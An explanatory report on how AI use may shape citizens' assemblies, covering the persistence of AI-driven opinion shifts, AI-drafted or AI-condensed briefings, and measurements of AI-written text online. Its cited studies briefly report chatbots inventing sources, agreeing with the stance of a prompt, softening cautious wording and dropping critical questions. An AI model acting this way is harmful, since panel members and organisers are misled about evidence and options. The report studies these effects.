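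Words can come into fashion without chatbots, and chatbots learn their vocabulary from human writing, so some of the words they use most may have been spreading already. A podcast guest who seems to be speaking freely may be working from notes that a chatbot drafted. Someone who has never used a chatbot can also pick up "delve" from a colleague, so organisers can't identify the members who use AI by counting such words in a panel's recordings.

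A word picked up from a chatbot does little harm by itself. A panel member who says she wants to "delve into" asteroid mining may have an opinion of it that is entirely her own. Framings matter more. Someone who has often watched a chatbot sort a question into economic benefits, environmental risks and stakeholder interests may do the same with space claims, and never ask whether a company can rightfully own an asteroid. If several members of a small group share the habit, the question may never come up. But many consultants and civil servants sort questions the same way, so a transcript alone would not show that AI was responsible.

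### What a washout period can do

The idea of a washout period comes from crossover trials, in which each patient takes two treatments, one after the other, in random order. Because each patient serves as their own comparison, the trial needs fewer people. But if the first drug is still active when the second period begins, the researchers will credit its effects to the wrong treatment, so they leave a gap between the treatments.

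For a drug, the length of the gap depends on the half-life, the time the body takes to clear half of what remains. After one half-life 50% is left, after two 25%, and after five about 3%, which is usually little enough to ignore.

The same arithmetic works for shifts in opinion if they fade in the same way. Suppose AI has moved a member's opinion by 10 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and the shift halves every h weeks. After t weeks, the remaining shift is 10 × (1/2)^(t/h). It reaches 1 point when t = h × log₂10, or about 3.3h. With a half-life of three weeks, the shift is 5 points after three weeks, 2.5 after six, 1.25 after nine and 1 after about ten.

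The persuasion experiments provide rough estimates of h, but their results differ. If 36% to 42% of a shift survives for a month, the half-life is between 3 and 3.5 weeks and the washout would take 10 to 12 weeks, which is a lot to ask of members, though some might manage it. If 14% survives for ten months, as Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026, the half-life is about 15 weeks and the washout takes nearly a year.

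These figures can't both describe a shift with one constant half-life. With a half-life of 3.5 weeks, the original 12.9 points would have fallen to about 0.002 after ten months, but the researchers measured 1.9. Even the lower bound of their confidence interval, 0.4, is far above the predicted value. The experiments used different models and participants, which may account for part of the discrepancy. It seems more likely that persuasion fades quickly at first and then much more slowly.

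Some of the shift may be permanent. Both results are also consistent with a 10-point shift in which 1.4 points are permanent and the other 8.6 halve every two and a half weeks. About 4 points would remain after a month and 1.4 after ten months, and the shift would never fall to 1 point. An organiser who assumes a constant half-life is assuming that none of the shift is permanent, and measurements at only two times, from two different experiments, can't show whether that is true.

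### Why years of daily use are different

Everything so far concerns people who had only one or two conversations with an AI. Someone who uses AI every day is influenced again before the earlier influence has faded, so the influence builds up, much as a drug taken daily builds up to a steady level in the body.

Suppose a weekly conversation with AI moves a panel member's opinion by 1 point, and each shift halves every four weeks. After several months, the total levels off at about 6.3 points, because the amount that fades each week equals the amount added. If she then stops using AI, the total takes between ten and eleven weeks to fall to 1 point. This assumes that the shifts all go in the same direction and add up, which no experiment has tested over that long a period. A chatbot that mostly agrees with its user might instead make her more certain of what she already thought.

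A passing opinion may also become settled over time. A participant in an experiment rates a policy and probably never thinks about it again. But a regular user may repeat the chatbot's argument to friends, defend it when they disagree, join a group because of it and find more reasons of her own. By then her opinion no longer depends on the chatbot, so there is little reason to expect it to fade when she stops using AI.

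Organisers would also have trouble knowing whether a washout had worked, because they have no record of what members thought before they started using AI. Researchers could recruit several hundred regular users, ask a random half of them to stop for three months and survey everyone each month. If the two groups' views diverged, the speed of the change would suggest how long a washout needs to be. The trial would have to account for people who secretly kept using AI, and it could not show what anyone would have believed in a world without chatbots.

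Until someone runs such a trial, any estimate of what fades is partly guesswork. After a few weeks of enforced abstention, a panel member may feel less impulse to take every question to a chatbot and may use less of its vocabulary. Her patience with difficult reading could come back with practice. A small shift in opinion on a subject she rarely thinks about would probably shrink a good deal within a few months. Convictions she has argued for in public seem much less likely to fade, as do framings so familiar that she no longer notices them.

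Knowledge may last longest. Medical researchers avoid crossover designs for treatments that cure a disease or teach a skill, because no gap between treatments will return the patient to the starting point. Much of what people get from AI is more like teaching than like a drug. If a chatbot has explained to a panel member that the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming the Moon, she will probably remember it for years. Forgetting it would make her a worse panel member, even though AI will have had a part in whatever she concludes from it.

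## Briefing materials, experts and staff

Organisers can't undo what members learned from AI before the panel began, but they decide what members read and hear during it. This includes expert testimony, the notes of each discussion and the briefing, which can shift both panels' views in the same direction if they share it.

Panel members can spend a lot of time on briefing materials. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Citizens' Jury* describes a 2024 jury on assisted dying in England, whose 30 members met for 24 hours over eight weeks and reviewed further material between sessions. An independent advisory board and a content group had curated the material for balance and accuracy, according to Civil Service World's *We ran England's first citizens' jury on assisted dying*. Many people may handle a briefing before members see it. Officials settle the question, researchers look for evidence,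 a writer drafts the text, reviewers argue about balance, and editors, translators and slide designers finish it. Any of them could use AI without telling the others.

### From the question to a draft

An official might ask a chatbot to turn a vague concern about claims in space into a question for the panel. "Should the world wait fifty years before allowing permanent claims?" and "How should the world license permanent claims?" sound similar, but the second rules out waiting. People also make this kind of mistake without AI. The framing of the Global Assembly, a worldwide citizens' assembly on climate, may have steered its members towards cutting emissions and away from adapting to a warmer climate.

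An AI can answer a different question from the one it was asked. *Questionable devices* (Waller, Moats and colleagues, 2024) describes British workshops in which eight groups of about eight people spent a day discussing ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air. Each group agreed on a question for ChatGPT (version 3.5) in the morning and read a print-out of its answer at the end of the day. One group asked how low-income families could help to remove carbon. Everything ChatGPT listed, such as sharing cars, would reduce emissions, which climate policy treats separately from carbon removal. Members of the group noticed the mismatch, but they had just spent a day learning the difference.

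The literature search largely determines which options a panel will consider. The workshops covered three methods of carbon removal, and most of ChatGPT's answers mentioned none of them. All but one of the answers introduced methods that the groups had not discussed, such as machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air. This isn't necessarily a fault, since some groups had asked for the five or ten best methods. But a writer who started from one of those lists might have left peatland restoration out of the briefing, and members would have had no reason to ask about it.

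AI can also invent sources. In *How AI could help citizens' assemblies make well-informed decisions* (Mowbray, 2024), a former public policy student reports that when ChatGPT drafted briefings for a citizens' assembly, it often cited papers, articles and websites that didn't exist. Newer models that search the web probably do this less. A fact-checker can catch an invented source by looking for it, but it is much harder to notice that the search missed a real one.

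Mowbray's test briefings on assisted dying were otherwise helpful. They summarised the main ethical and legal considerations, and she thought AI could make such material easier for the public to read. But they contained no case studies or personal testimony, and panel members usually deliberate by telling each other about their own experiences. A briefing that doesn't mention patients or relatives might encourage members to discuss principles and procedures and keep quiet about a parent's death. Mowbray judged the texts herself, and no assembly used them, so the test doesn't show whether this would happen.

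She also found that ChatGPT tended to agree with the stance of the prompt, which makes it a poor judge of balance. A writer who asks why waiting fifty years would be wise will get a better case for waiting than one who asks why it would be foolish. A writer could ask for both cases and print them side by side, but would still have to decide whether they were equally strong.

Members of a real assembly in Finland received a briefing partly condensed by AI. Jäske, Leino and colleagues (2025) describe the assembly in *Tekoäly puntaroivan kansalaiskeskustelun tukena*. About 50 people discussed household energy use in January and February 2025. Most of the briefing came from public bodies and other specialists, but the researchers used ChatGPT to condense the government's medium-term climate plan. They asked for 700 to 1,000 words. The first attempts were about 300 words and covered the plan's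 themes rather haphazardly. After revising the prompt, the researchers got several versions of about 500 words, chose one, and added details such as the timetable for the next plan.

What members read about the plan therefore depended on what ChatGPT happened to keep and which version the researchers preferred. A human summariser would also have left things out but could have explained why. The organisers told members about the AI use at the first meeting, after sending them the briefing.

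### Editing, translation and slides

If an editor asks a chatbot to make a cautious text more readable, the chatbot may remove some of the caution, even though editing isn't supposed to change the content. In the carbon removal workshops, one participant pointed out that the experts' material contained phrases such as "poorly understood", while ChatGPT described methods as "promising". Another said that ChatGPT's text had made her feel a lot more positive about carbon removal, and that the methods from earlier in the day seemed "wishy-washy" by comparison. These are individual remarks, and Waller and colleagues didn't measure how opinions changed. The two texts also covered different methods, so the wording may not explain all of the contrast.

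Translation can change the meaning of a briefing for some members but not others. In the space example, "claim", "title" and "right of use" have different legal meanings, and a machine translation might use one word for all three. Machine translation is also worse in languages with little training text. A member who reads the briefing in a minority language could therefore answer a slightly different question from members who read the original. A human translator who knows the subject can prevent this but adds to the panel's costs.

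Slides put the material into lists, and people tend to trust lists. All but one of ChatGPT's answers in the British workshops were in list form, and participants in almost every group treated the text as an overview, a summary or even a comprehensive account. An option missing from a list of five is easy to overlook. The order may also matter, if members pay most attention to whatever comes first. Organisers can address this cheaply by printing several versions of the booklet with the options in different orders.

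### Experts and their answers

Expert witnesses write their own slides and speeches, often shortly before the session, and organisers rarely see the drafts. Organisers can ask each witness beforehand whether AI helped with the preparation. Written answers probably carry more risk than spoken ones. In the Finnish assembly, experts answered leftover questions between meetings, and a busy expert could easily give these to a chatbot. Taking the answers in a recorded phone call would make that less likely.

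*Testing an AI Chatbot in a Citizens' Assembly* (Blank, 2026) describes a German panel on democratic participation in a mid-sized municipality in North Rhine-Westphalia. Researchers at the University of Wuppertal filled a database with what the experts had told the panel, and members could ask a chatbot about it whenever they liked. Blank studied the effects through observation, surveys and interviews, but her abstract for a September 2026 conference gives no results.

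Limiting a chatbot to expert material should keep out some errors, but the chatbot still selects passages and chooses the words. Jäske and colleagues, who used ChatGPT themselves, also point out that organisers can't be certain a commercial model draws only on the documents they supplied.

If organisers compare an AI-assisted panel with an unassisted panel, a chatbot like the German one belongs with the assisted panel. The unassisted panel would need some other way to reach the experts between sessions, such as a telephone line. Otherwise its members would have less information as well as less AI, and the organisers couldn't tell which had caused any difference in the results.

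### When AI condenses what members say

The Finnish organisers also used ChatGPT to condense members' contributions. At the first meeting, ChatGPT turned the small groups' questions into nine questions for the experts. Members wrote the questions themselves at the second meeting, and ChatGPT did so again at the third. After each meeting, members rated the questions from 0 to 10.

| Meeting | Who wrote the final questions | Useful | Understandable | Varied |
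|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | ChatGPT | 7.9 | 8.2 | 7.0 |
| Second | Members | 5.6 | 5.4 | 7.7 |
| Third | ChatGPT | 4.4 | 4.7 | 5.9 |

The members' own questions also scored well below ChatGPT's first set on usefulness and clarity, so these ratings don't show that AI made the questions worse. Jäske and colleagues suggest that vague questions suited the general topic of the first meeting better than the narrower topics of the third, and that the novelty may have worn off. The procedure had also changed. For one topic at the third meeting, ChatGPT cut each group's list to two questions, which members could ask in either order but couldn't edit. According to the facilitators, nearly every group ended up with the same questions.

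The researchers noticed a more serious problem with the first set. Critical questions had disappeared, including one about whether Finland had to belong to the electricity exchange and what would happen if it left, and so had questions beginning with "why". Yet members had given this set their highest ratings for usefulness. People may not notice which questions are missing, so a satisfaction survey is a poor test for omissions. When members wrote their own questions, the experts told the organisers afterwards that some of the questions had put them in a difficult position.

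ChatGPT's summary of the facts seems to have done less damage, perhaps because members could change it. It condensed 27 draft statements about the energy system into at most ten. Members then edited these in small groups and voted for eight to include in their final statement. A fact-check found only one that needed correcting. ChatGPT also sorted more than 120 draft recommendations into themes. The editing took longer than the organisers had allowed, and one facilitator wondered whether people would write less carefully if they thought of their text as raw material for AI.

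An unassisted panel needs human note-takers, but they have biases too. Jäske and colleagues suggest that AI could draft recommendations from full transcripts to avoid gaps in facilitators' notes, although members might speak less freely if they knew AI would analyse the transcripts. A simpler safeguard is for the note-taker to read the notes aloud before the group breaks up, while members still remember what they said. An audio recording can settle later disputes without AI.

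### How far a briefing can move a panel

The harm from a slanted briefing depends on how much briefings change opinions, and the Finnish results give a rough idea of the scale. Jäske and colleagues asked members about five energy policies and seven policy goals, at recruitment and again after the last meeting. Five of the 12 average ratings showed statistically significant changes, of between 0.4 and 0.7 points on a scale of 0 to 10. With 12 tests, one or two of these changes could be due to chance.

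The figures also cover everything that happened in about three months, including the expert sessions, the discussions and the news. There was no comparison group, so the briefing's share is unknown. A factual quiz included one question that named the climate plan ChatGPT had condensed, and members did no better on it at the end (0.80 out of 1) than at the start (0.83). They improved most on a question about energy poverty. But one quiz question, which most members could already answer, is very weak evidence of a summary's quality.

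The largest shift in Finland was 0.69 points, or 0.29 standard deviations, since members' ratings on that question had a standard deviation of about 2.4. To convert this into votes, suppose the ratings on space claims follow a bell curve with the same spread, and 40 of 100 members rate postponement highly enough to vote for it. If everyone's rating rises by 0.69 points, about 51 will vote for it. Raising the vote from 40 to 60, as in the earlier example of a slanted booklet, would take a shift of about 1.2 points, nearly twice as large.

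A biased booklet probably couldn't move a panel that far on a familiar subject, but it could still change a narrow majority. It might have a larger effect on an unfamiliar subject like space claims. The effect could also exceed the Finnish figures, because a balanced briefing may push members in opposite directions and leave the average almost unchanged, while a slanted one pushes most of them the same way.

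Organisers could isolate the booklet's effect by repeating the opinion questions after members have read it and before they first meet. They could also test the booklet on other people in advance, giving half an AI-assisted version and half a version written without AI. With the same spread of ratings, they would need about 370 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.7 points. This would be expensive for a local panel but affordable for a trial that already pays for two panels of 100.

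### Keeping AI out of the materials

An authorship log is a signed record of who wrote each passage, which sources they used and which tools helped them. It should also cover searches, translation and slides, since a log of drafting alone would miss much of the AI use described here. Keeping earlier drafts helps show how a passage developed. But someone can retype a chatbot's text or lie, and detectors of AI-written text make too many errors to be conclusive. An honest writer may also forget that the answer at the top of a search page came from AI.

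Short disclosures can leave out important steps even when nobody is hiding anything. The Finnish assembly's final statement, published as the University of Turku's *Energia aiheisen kansalaiskokouksen kannanotto* (2025), discloses in one sentence that AI condensed the questions for experts and grouped the draft facts and recommendations. Jäske and colleagues report in a longer account that ChatGPT also reduced the number of draft facts and condensed part of the briefing. The organisers published both accounts, but someone who read only the disclosure sentence would underestimate what AI had done.

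Having two teams draft the briefing materials separately can reveal choices that neither team would notice alone. If one team lists temporary licences for asteroid mining and the other doesn't, the organisers know to discuss the difference. Agreement is less informative, because both teams may have used the same search engine or absorbed the same framing from years of chatbot use. A second team also roughly doubles the cost of drafting.

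Advocates are often better at finding omissions, because they have a reason to look. Mining companies and campaigners for a moratorium could each mark up the draft and propose corrections, and an editor could publish any disputes that remain. But advocates might write their comments with AI, and well-funded groups would probably submit more comments. Some omissions also don't harm any organised group. For example, both sides may be indifferent if the draft leaves out an option that would mainly help countries without a space programme.

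Using only texts published before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would exclude almost all chatbot writing. This could work fairly well for the legal side of the space question, since the main treaty dates from 1967, but launch costs and companies' plans change much faster. In the Finnish case, the cut-off would have allowed the 2022 climate plan and excluded the ministry's November 2024 memo. Organisers would need printed or archived copies, because a web page with an old date may contain recent edits. They would also have to find and select the texts without AI, or AI would still influence what members read.

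Witnesses who speak without notes can't read out a chatbot's script, and members can interrupt them with questions. These witnesses may still repeat arguments they learned from AI. A ban on notes also favours confident speakers and makes mistakes with figures more likely. Allowing each witness one page of sourced figures would avoid most of those mistakes. This arrangement, combined with questions that members write themselves, seems a better use of effort than trying to find out how every witness prepared.

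### Research that used AI

A briefing writer who never uses AI could still pass on its output, because the researchers she cites may have used it. For example, Jäske and colleagues disclose in a note under their report's summary that ChatGPT wrote it and that they checked and edited it. A writer with forty reports to read might well rely on that summary alone.

Strictly, a panel is no longer AI-free if its briefing cites research that used AI. But excluding all such research would rule out a growing share of recent studies, and the briefing's writer couldn't identify every one, because researchers don't always disclose their AI use. It seems more sensible to consider what the AI did in each study.

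If astronomers use machine learning to estimate how much metal an asteroid contains, other astronomers can check the estimate against separate measurements, and it doesn't address whether claims on asteroids should be postponed. A literature review for which a chatbot chose the studies is riskier, because readers can't see which studies it rejected. The most worrying case is a policy paper in which a chatbot weighed the interests of mining companies against those of future generations, because the panel is supposed to make that judgement itself.

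The writer could therefore cite the asteroid estimate, repeat the literature search by hand, and use the policy paper only for its underlying data. The briefing would still contain some AI influence, but if that influence came from other systems, the panel could serve as a control for the AI adviser. If the adviser runs on the same model that helped write the cited research, both panels may receive some of the same framing, and the comparison will understate the model's influence on them.

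## Measuring how much of a person's information AI has shaped

Organisers can record who wrote each page of a briefing, but nobody keeps such a record of the news articles, web pages and search results that members read at home. To estimate this ambient exposure, organisers need to know what share of each kind of source AI has written and how much of each kind a member reads. Researchers have made much more progress on the first than the second.

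### How much AI-written text there is

For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, published by the Pew Research Center in August 2026, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues took 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots of the web made between January 2021 and July 2026 and held by Common Crawl, a non-profit archive. They ran all the pages through Open Pangram, which looks for patterns of wording typical of AI. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages showed significant signs that AI had written or edited them.

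Many of those pages are older than ChatGPT, which lowers the figure. Among pages published since its release, the share was 35%. According to Pew Research Center's methodology for the study, this second estimate covers only pages with a publication date in their code, which make up 10% to 15% of each snapshot and may not resemble the rest. In 2026 the detector flagged 9.35% of pages on .com domains, 4.59% on .org domains, and about 1% on .edu and .gov domains, which mostly belong to American universities and government bodies.

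A panel member probably learns more about claims in space from newspapers than from a random web page. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) covers 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online in summer 2025. Pangram's commercial detector labelled 5.2% of them AI-generated and another 3.9% a mixture of human and AI writing, for a total of 9.1%. In a sample of 200 flagged articles, only seven disclosed the AI use.

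The rate varies widely around the average. The detector flagged 1.7% of articles in papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% in smaller ones. It flagged 4.3% of articles on conflict and war but 16.1% on science and technology, where a story about asteroid mining would probably appear. At the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, it flagged 4.5% of opinion pieces, compared with 0.7% of news articles from the same period. Readers are most likely to find arguments for or against waiting fifty years in opinion pieces.

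Some of Russell's co-authors work for Pangram, which sells the detector, but a rival company's detector matched its results on 88% of 1,000 test articles. The team has since added articles up to 12 June 2026 and rescored the originals with a newer version of the detector, according to AI News Audit's *Updates* (2025). The site's figure for the summer of 2025 is still about 9%.

Other counts are much higher. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* estimates that AI mostly wrote about half of the English-language articles published online in early 2026, a share that has barely changed since early 2025. Graphite is a marketing agency, but it used three detectors and published their error rates. The largest study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, October 2026), examined 5.1 million pages in many languages and estimated that 24% of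 pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited.

| Count | What the researchers sampled | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English-language pages of any age, July 2026 | Significant signs of AI writing or editing | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release | The same | 35% |
| Russell and colleagues | American newspaper articles, summer 2025 | Wholly or partly AI-written | 9.1% |
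| Graphite | New English-language articles, first quarter of 2026 | Mostly AI-written | 49.9% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age and language, August 2026 | AI-written or AI-edited, corrected for detector error | 24% |

### Why the figures disagree

The counts differ in whether they include old text. Graphite looked only at new articles, while Visokay and colleagues also counted older pages, such as a plumber's website that hasn't been updated since 2015. If AI writes half of all new articles each year, its share of the whole web will keep rising as new pages are added.

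This doesn't fully reconcile the two studies. If AI's share of new pages were constant, its share of all pages would rise more and more slowly. But Visokay and colleagues found that growth sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 points a year since then. AI may have spread fastest on pages that aren't articles, such as those of shops and small businesses.

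Estimates also depend on what counts as AI content. Graphite counted an article only if AI had written most of it, while Russell and colleagues also counted articles with some AI-written passages. An even looser definition can produce a very high estimate. *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of websites dominated by AI text, cites a report by the search-marketing company Ahrefs that 74% of new web pages "include" AI content.

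The gap between the estimates from Bestvater and colleagues at Pew Research Center and from Visokay and colleagues is more puzzling, because both teams used Common Crawl and the same open detector. For English-only pages, Visokay and colleagues estimate 33%, more than three times Pew's figure. They excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, about 42% of the archive, while Pew's methodology mentions no minimum length. If Pew's sample had the same proportion of short pages, and AI wrote none of them, 33% of the longer pages would be about 19% of all pages. That would account for over half of the gap. The rest may come from how each team handled the detector's errors.

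### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of human-written pages it flags, and its sensitivity is the share of AI-written pages it catches. Anyone who knows both can estimate the true share of AI-written pages:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

This is the same correction that organisers could use to count secret AI users on a panel. In Pew's .com data, for example, the detector flagged 9.35% of pages in 2026 and 1.09% in early 2021. Hardly any web pages can have been AI-written in early 2021, so 1.09% is a reasonable estimate of the false-positive rate. With an assumed sensitivity of 95%, the true share in 2026 is (9.35 − 1.09) / (95 − 1.09), or about 8.8%.

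Of 10,000 .com pages, 880 would be AI-written. The detector would correctly flag 836 of them and wrongly flag about 99 of the other 9,120, for a total of 935 pages, or 9.35%.

The 95% is only an assumption. Visokay and colleagues tested the open detector on AI texts, mostly from models of about 2023, and it caught 72%. At that sensitivity, the true share on .com would be 11.6%. But they estimate 29.5%, which Pew's figures would give only if the detector had caught about 29% of AI-written pages. That rate seems low even for a detector that misses a lot of light editing.

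Their own estimate has weaknesses too. It depends mostly on the open Pangram model, because the second detector, which they used on pages containing English, did little better than chance on real web pages. For now, organisers should probably calculate with both 8.8% and 29.5% to see whether the difference matters.

The false-positive rate has to come from the same kind of page as those being studied. In Visokay and colleagues' study, the detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, but 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. Applying the .com false-positive rate of 1.09% to Pew's .gov pages gives a negative estimate of the share written by AI, because the detector flagged only 0.76% of them in 2026. Using the .gov rate from early 2021, 0.41%, gives an estimate of about 0.4%. That estimate is shaky because it compares about five flagged pages in 2026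 with two in 2021.

A false-positive rate may also go out of date. If words that chatbots overuse spread into human writing, detectors will wrongly flag more of it than they did in 2021, so the correction will subtract too little and the estimate of AI writing will be too high.

### From what is published to what one person reads

The share of published text that is AI-written is a poor guide to how much AI-written text people read. Graphite says that mostly AI-written articles largely don't appear in Google's results or ChatGPT's answers. Visokay and colleagues sorted websites by how many important sites link to them. AI had written or edited text on 11.6% of pages in the best-connected group, which includes Yahoo and the *Financial Times*, and on 27.5% in the least-connected group, which consists largely of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. Most people probably spend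 far more time on sites in the best-connected group.

An exposure score takes this into account. It estimates how much of what a person reads, hears and watches AI has shaped. To calculate it, organisers multiply each source's share of the person's attention by the share of that source that AI has shaped, and add up the results:

exposure score = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + a₃s₃ + …

Here a₁ is the first source's share of attention, s₁ is the share of that source shaped by AI, and the attention shares add up to 1.

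Suppose a panel member spends an hour reading on a weekday evening. The minutes below are invented. The newspaper rates come from Russell and colleagues, and the 8.8% rate for other websites comes from Pew's data.

| What she reads | Minutes | Share shaped by AI | Minutes of AI-shaped text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large national newspaper | 25 | 1.7% | 0.4 |
| A local newspaper | 10 | 9.3% | 0.9 |
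| Other .com pages | 20 | 8.8% | 1.8 |
| AI summaries above search results | 5 | 100% | 5.0 |
| Total | 60 | 13.5% | 8.1 |

Her score is 13.5%, even if she has never opened a chatbot. With the higher estimate of 29.5% for .com pages, it would be 20.4%. Either way, the five minutes of search summaries add more to her score than the 35 minutes of newspapers. If she spent those five minutes on ordinary .com pages instead, her score would fall from 13.5% to 5.9%. So blocking search summaries may be one of the easiest ways to reduce ambient exposure.

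The score counts an article with two AI-written paragraphs as entirely AI-written, and it applies average rates to newspapers that may be far from average. It also doesn't measure influence. Russell and colleagues' detector rated weather reports as the articles most likely to be AI-written, but a member could read one every morning without encountering an argument.

For a panel on space claims, organisers could calculate a second score that covers only what members read about space. This score would be more relevant but much less reliable, because most people read very little on the subject. If someone has read four articles about asteroids in the past year, a single AI-written one would raise their score from 0% to 25%.

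### Where the attention shares could come from

Few people can say how many minutes they spent on each website last month, but market research companies already collect this information from volunteers who install tracking software, often for a reward. Two studies show how researchers could turn these records into exposure scores.

In *Exposed*, Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2026) measured how often Americans visit websites that track them. They obtained a month of browsing records for 1,132 adults, about 6.3 million visits, and used a scanning tool to count the trackers on each site. They then calculated the average number of trackers per visit for each person. Organisers could do the same calculation with the share of AI-written text on each site instead of the number of trackers.

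The scan succeeded for 53% of the sites, which received 76% of the visits. Shen and colleagues assumed that the missing sites were missing at random. This assumption may be less safe for AI text, because websites that block scanners could differ systematically from those that don't. Suppose researchers can check 76% of a panel member's browsing and find that 20% of that portion is AI-shaped. The share for all her browsing would be about 15% if none of the rest is AI-shaped, and 39% if all of it is.

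Shen and colleagues also separated the total number of trackers from the number per visit. People encountered an average of 27,407 advertising trackers, but the median was 9,738 because a few people browsed far more than everyone else. The average per visit was about 5 and the median about 4. Organisers should record both the total and the rate for AI text. Someone who reads for six hours a day with a score of 10% encounters 36 minutes of AI-shaped text, compared with 15 minutes for someone who reads for half an hour with a score of 50%.

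Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, used records from the home computers of over 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. Their "exposure" measure differs from the one here. They rated how far ChatGPT could do what people used each website for, then weighted the ratings by how long each household had spent on each site in 2021, instead of by its number of visits. A household whose score was one standard deviation higher was 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024.

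Time is probably a better weight than visits, since a person may open ten pages in a minute and then read the eleventh for half an hour. The company that supplied the data to Blank and colleagues removes visits shorter than three seconds and ends a session after 30 minutes of inactivity. But it tracks a household's computer, so researchers can't tell whether the panel member or someone else in the household was reading.

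Even when time is recorded accurately, it can overstate how much a person read. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) reports an experiment in which some readers of a news site could use AI search. These readers received an average of 126 words in AI answers, about 6% of all the text in the articles they opened and the answers they saw. On search pages with an AI answer, they spent 0.861 seconds for each word of the answer. At that rate, they would spend 86 seconds on a page with a 100-word answer, which most adults could read in under 30. They may have been waiting for the answer, looking at links or doing something else. Weighting by time could therefore give quite different scores from weighting by words.

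An average for a whole site can also mislead. A member who reads only the opinion pages of a national newspaper encounters more AI text than one who reads only its news. Researchers could run a detector on each article a member opens, but they would need a list of those articles, which might reveal an illness, a divorce or a job search. Many members would reasonably refuse to provide one, and those who agreed might have unusual reading habits.

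A less intrusive method is to ask members which sources they use, then estimate their time on each from the typical minutes recorded in an existing browsing panel. The resulting scores would be too rough for judging individuals but might be adequate for comparing deliberative panels by AI exposure.

### Writing, editing, ranking and informing

Existing measurements mostly cover text that AI wrote from scratch or edited. Detectors are best at recognising text written from scratch, while results for edited or co-written text depend heavily on the detector. Visokay and colleagues tested two detectors on 258 essays and scientific texts that people had written together with AI, where the AI had typically produced about three-quarters of the words. The open Pangram model flagged 94% of these texts and the other detector flagged 34%. Two research teams using different detectors could therefore check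 the same newspaper and report very different amounts of AI use.

Translation can hide AI writing from detectors. When Russell and colleagues had AI translate 300 English articles into 12 other languages, their detector gave the translations AI-likelihood scores that were 13% lower on average than those of the originals. The drop was largest for Vietnamese, so a panel member's score may understate how much AI has shaped her information if she reads the news in that language.

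Text detectors cannot identify articles that AI ranked or selected, because ranking and selection leave the wording unchanged. The definition of an exposure score includes selection by AI, but selection can then account for most of the score. If the member in the example found all her .com pages through a search engine that uses AI to rank results, her score would rise from 13.5% to 44%. If an algorithm also arranged her newspapers' front pages, her score would approach 100%. Organisers would learn more from two separate scores, one for text that AI wrote or edited and one for text that it selected.

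AI can also inform a text without leaving any trace in it. A journalist might ask a chatbot for the main arguments about property in space, check the facts, and write every sentence herself. A detector would correctly label the article human-written, but its choice of arguments could still be the chatbot's. A score that relies on detectors will therefore miss this influence, however accurate the detectors become. Researchers can only find out by asking journalists how they work, and not all will answer frankly.

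### Asking members about AI use, or checking their logs

Organisers have to measure a member's own conversations with chatbots separately. The simplest way is to ask, but members may report too little AI use or too much. Blank and colleagues note that people may under-report it because they think others disapprove. According to the technology news site The Next Web, many Americans in Pew's 2026 survey data also used products with AI features, such as smartwatches and smart speakers, without identifying them as AI tools. In the drone survey, 38.8% of Xu and Malkin's MTurk participants said AI had helped them with the questions, but some of them may have been clicking answers at random.

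Logs don't depend on memory or honesty, but they are incomplete. In *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2025) examined about 2.5 million page visits by 900 American adults in March 2025. Only 13% visited the website of a chatbot or other AI tool that month, whereas a third of Americans in a Pew survey the previous August said they had used a chatbot at some point.

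People may have answered accurately, since "at some point" covers much more than a month and the browsing records left out phone apps and probably many work computers. The records are more useful for measuring ambient exposure. They show that 58% of people made at least one search that produced an AI summary, more than four times the share who visited an AI tool's website.

Members could also share their chat histories. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) used histories that ChatGPT users had donated. Donors and non-donors said they used ChatGPT about equally often, which suggests that willingness to share didn't depend much on how heavily people used it. But both groups were established ChatGPT users. Of the 408 eligible donors, 76.5% also used at least one other AI service more than once a month, so a history from one company would miss some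 of their conversations.

Organisers could ask every member about AI use and check the answers of a few volunteers against their logs. If people who say they use AI "about once a week" turn out to use it on three days a week, organisers can adjust everyone's answers accordingly. Organisers wouldn't have to read any conversations, because the volunteers could count the days themselves, search their histories for words such as "asteroid", and report only the totals.

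### Apps, messages, video and speech

Most estimates of AI-written text leave out the places where many people spend much of their time online. Common Crawl can't reach pages behind a login or content inside apps. Visokay and colleagues also excluded short standalone posts and comments, so their 24% estimate doesn't cover social media. Chapekis and colleagues had no data from apps or personalised feeds, and Blank and colleagues had none from phones. A panel member who gets most of her news from TikTok might have an almost empty browsing record.

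Private messages are even harder to study. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) surveyed 647 Americans in November 2024, and 45.7% said they had used AI in the previous two weeks to write or edit a message to someone else. A panel member who receives such a message has no reliable way to recognise it. Organisers can't simply run her inbox through a detector either, because her friends haven't agreed to take part and most messages are too short for a detector to work well.

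Researchers could transcribe videos and podcasts and run AI-text detectors on the transcripts, but detectors trained on written text may make more mistakes on speech. A presenter may also change an AI-written script enough to hide its origin when reading it aloud. Ordinary conversations usually aren't recorded at all. If a colleague explains to a panel member over lunch why nobody should own the Moon, neither of them may remember that the argument came from a chatbot.

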